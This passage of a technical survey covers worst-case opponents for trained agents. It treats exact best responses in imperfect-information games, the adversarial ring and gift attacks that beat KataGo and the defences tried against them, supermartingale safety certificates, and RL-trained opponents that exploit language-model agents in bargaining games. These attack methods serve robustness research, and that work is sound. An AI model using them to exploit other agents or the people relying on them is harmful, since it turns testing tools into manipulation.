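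Working with the network's formula avoids writing out a table, but makes the questions harder to answer. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a common type of network produce an output in a given range. The problem is this hard even for a single decision, before considering an opponent who plans a sequence of moves.

### Exact best responses in games with billions of states

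Exact best responses can still be computed for some surprisingly large games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) computed them for five games where each player sees only part of the state. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, both played on nine-cell boards, players don't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

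| Game | States | Information states | Seconds per best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 |

An information state is everything a player has seen and done so far. Finding a best response under partial observation is undecidable in general, but these games are short enough to list every information state. The program turns the fixed policy into a vector $x$ with one entry for each sequence of the player's own moves, so that the expected payoff against an opponent's vector $y$ is $x^{\top}Ay$. It computes $A^{\top}x$ in one pass over the game, without ever storing the enormous matrix $A$. Each entry of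 $A^{\top}x$ is the contribution of one of the opponent's sequences to the payoff. The program then works backwards from the end of the game to find the opponent's best moves. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such games, ran out of memory on all five of these, even with 256 gigabytes.

Rudolph and colleagues measure a pair of policies, one for each role:

$$\text{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\Bigl(\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Bigr),$$

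where $J$ is the first player's expected payoff. This is the average of the two players' shortfalls. The value of the game cancels out, so nobody needs to know it. In the original example game, the trained agent and its obliging environment together score $(3/4-0)/2=3/8$, the average of the agent's 1/2 and the environment's 1/4.

With this tool, they compared seven training algorithms. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, with three runs per setting, and then ran the best five settings ten more times. The 7,000 runs, each ten million steps long, took more than 345,000 processor hours. Three of the algorithms were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which shift a policy's probabilities towards moves that earn more. The other four were designed for adversarial games, but none did better. PSRO, one of these four, repeatedly trains best responses to earlier policies. Its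 median exploitability was close to 1 on all four board games, which is about as bad as possible.

Even the better policies were still quite exploitable. One policy-gradient method reached an exploitability of about 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, so its worst opponent would win about 60 per cent of games. A solver that keeps a table of all information states reached an exploitability below 0.001.

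The policy-gradient methods did best with a much larger bonus for randomness than common software libraries use by default, which may explain their poor reputation in adversarial games. Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only one version of some families of algorithms, and that four of their five games are very similar.

The first player in ordinary Dark Hex has a strategy that always wins. To prove that a strategy does this, it is enough to compute its exact probability of winning against an opponent who picks every legal move with equal probability. That opponent plays every possible sequence of moves with some positive probability, so a strategy that beats it with probability exactly 1 beats every opponent. Winning a million sampled games would not prove this, because a losing sequence might be too rare to appear in the sample.

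### Learned attackers find only part of the harm

When developers can't compute the best response, they can search for a good one. If the agent's policy is held fixed, the opponent faces a single-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an attacker. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) does this for large games and proposes measuring how much training the attacker needs.

Let $\hat\tau$ be the best attacker found, and let $L$ be a success probability that someone has proved for every opponent. Then

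$$L\;\le\;\inf_\tau P(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;P(\sigma,\hat\tau),$$

so the exploitability is at least $v-P(\sigma,\hat\tau)$ and at most $v-L$. Better attackers can only raise the first of these numbers. Only a proof can lower the second.

The two can differ greatly. If the agent always moves to *e* in the original game, an attacker that sends play back with probability 0.999 achieves nothing, because the token still gets through eventually. The attack works only when that probability is exactly 1, so an attacker that learns by making small changes to its probabilities would see no improvement until it reached 1.

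Some methods save computation by searching less of the game. In poker, a local best response looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody raises or folds for the rest of the hand. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, uses both this method and attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The local best response gives a quick lower bound on how much a program could lose to its worst opponent.

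*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains attackers against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers earned an average reward of about 1.0 per round against an early version and less against later ones. The falling reward alone doesn't show whether Solly became safer or only harder to learn against.

Ordinary matches between agents are an even weaker test. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that card-game agents of nearly equal strength against each other were 28 percentage points apart when each faced a learned attacker. It trained only one attacker per agent, so luck in training may account for some of the gap. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' quirks and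 are themselves easy to exploit, so it computes exact best responses in games small enough to allow it.

In the fighting game Street Fighter, agents trained against other learning agents were harder to exploit than one trained alone, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A newly trained attacker still learned to win more than half its matches against each of them.

### Attacks on the Go program KataGo

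KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search of possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though even amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned to use the method without a computer's help, and it also worked against other Go programs.

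The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. Training this way approximates a best response in an MDP with too many states for any computer to list, since Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

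- **Studying the attack.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the training games from positions typical of the attack.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo.
- **A different network.** The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches.

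The first two defences each worked well against the attacks used in their training, but new attackers defeated all three. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defender searches before each move. The researchers estimate that 64 visits are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

| Defender | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
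| KataGo December 2023, studied the attack | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, studied the attack | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, studied more attacks | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after the arms race | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after the arms race | ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
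| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. More search helps KataGo against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

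If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is a win rate of 50 per cent. An attacker that wins 97 per cent of its games therefore shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47, and one that wins 56 per cent shows that it is at least 0.06. An attacker that wins 42 per cent doesn't show that the agent is exploitable, since a perfect player could also lose that often to another perfect player. That win rate is still alarming if the attacker plays Go badly, because its wins then come from blunders that a human would avoid.

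The new attacker in the arms race used less than 5 per cent of the computation that had gone into the defended network. Within the arms race, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from. Some intermediate versions of KataGo looked safer than they were because their attackers had got stuck during training. The final attacker beat those versions too.

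KataGo's training project announced stronger networks in March and April 2026. Its update log covers their playing strength but not ring attacks. The win rates above are for networks from May 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether the new ones are vulnerable. A network rated higher against other versions of KataGo could still misjudge a ring.

### Certificates that cover every opponent

A certificate for a fixed policy has to bound all opponents at once. One kind assigns a number $V(s)\ge0$ to every state $s$, as a measure of danger, and meets three conditions:

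1. $V$ is at most 1 at the start.
2. $V$ is at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state.
3. Until the agent reaches the goal or $V$ reaches $\beta$, each step lowers $V$ on average by at least some fixed amount, whatever the environment does.

The agent then reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1-1/\beta$. A non-negative supermartingale (a quantity that never rises on average) that starts at 1 has at most a $1/\beta$ chance of ever reaching $\beta$. Play can't go on forever, because $V$ would have to keep falling and would drop below 0. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same bound for systems that change continuously under random noise.

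For example, suppose a robot starts one cell from its goal, with a staircase ten cells from the goal in the other direction. The robot's policy moves it one cell towards the goal at each step, but the environment can push it one cell away instead, with any probability up to 1/3. Let $V=1.9^{k-1}$ when the robot is $k$ cells from the goal. One step multiplies $V$ on average by at most

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac1{1.9}+\tfrac13\cdot1.9\approx0.984,$$

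so $V$ falls by at least 1.6 per cent. At the staircase, $V$ is $1.9^9\approx323$, which guarantees a safe arrival with probability at least 0.9969. The exact worst case is 0.9990. The calculation never asks how the environment chooses its pushes, so the guarantee also covers an environment that remembers the past or changes its behaviour after testing.

In a finite game, the numbers $x_v$ from the auditor's linear program do a similar job, because $1-x_v$ never rises on average.

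A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so one program trains a second neural network to represent $V$ and another program checks it. The checker typically divides the state space into small cells and tests the third condition at one point in each. If $V$ passes there with a large enough margin, a limit on how fast the networks' outputs can change extends the result to the rest of the cell. If the test fails, the checker returns the cell as a new training example.

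The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 2023, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues applied the method to three control tasks, including balancing a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed. Dividing each variable into 1,000 steps gives a million cells for the pendulum, but would give $10^{36}$ for a drone described by twelve variables.

Reachability bounds start from a set of possible states and calculate a larger set that is sure to contain every state the system can reach next. If the set never touches an unsafe state, no opponent within the model can cause harm. The difficulty is keeping the sets small. Suppose part of a network computes

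$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 2. The true output lies between 0 and 1. A program that bounds each term separately finds 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so it can only say that $y$ lies between −1 and 2. Splitting the range of $x$ in half narrows this to 0 to 2. Each layer and each time step can add more slack, and the bounds may soon include a collision that can never happen.

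A failed search for a certificate doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe. *Training with Hard Constraints* describes developers repeatedly retraining a policy and trying to certify it, with little guidance on what to change. Its remedy is to learn the controller and the certificate together.

Recent work extends certificates to other settings. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers tasks that never end, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers models whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) considers value functions, which reinforcement learning computes to estimate future reward. Most certificates for neural policies treat disturbances as random noise with a known distribution. For a certificate to cover an adversary, the third condition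 must hold for every move the adversary could make.

### Opponents for language-model agents

Language models now negotiate and make strategic choices for users, and researchers have begun to look for their worst opponents. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models a game with two choices per player. In one version, with prizes in dollars listed for the model first and its opponent second, the payoffs are:

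| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Model plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, the model plays Top half the time. When allowed to reason before answering, all six models went for the large prize and played Top in at least 95 per cent of replies to games with these proportions, much like human subjects. Against a model that plays Top 95 per cent of the time, an opponent who always plays Right earns $19.50 on average instead of the equilibrium $15, and leaves the model with $10.50. By playing Top with probability 1/8, the model could guarantee itself $18.75. (The equilibrium strategy guarantees only $15, because the players' interests are not exactly opposed.)

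How much an opponent can gain also depends on what it knows. In versions where Top and Left gave the model no higher a payoff than Bottom and Right, the model Gemma 4 picked whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had varied the order of the options, so Gemma's choices looked like a perfect 50–50 mix. An opponent who saw only the totals would gain nothing, but one who knew the wording of the prompt could win every time. Access to a random number generator helped the models follow probabilities stated in the prompt, but most remained exploitable in the game.

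In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train opponents against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B. In one of their games, two players who value coins differently exchange messages and then each ask for a number of coins. If they ask for more coins than there are, each gets a share proportional to their request. With ten coins, a player who asks for five gets only 3.3 if the opponent asks for ten. The trained opponents learned to exploit the model's cooperativeness.

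The researchers then trained other models with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the opponent's learning into account. The resulting agents cooperate but punish greed, and opponents trained against them in the same way failed to exploit them. But these opponents were maximising their own rewards. An opponent trained to reduce the agent's reward, even if that reduced its own, might do more damage.

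None of this comes close to a proof. Each learned opponent gives a lower bound on the possible harm, but an opponent that fails to cause harm gives no upper bound. A language model's state includes the whole conversation, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token messages. A certificate would have to cover all of them, plus everything the opponent could do after each reply. A shield avoids this by restricting the agent's actions, but it can prevent only the harms that its model of the environment describes.
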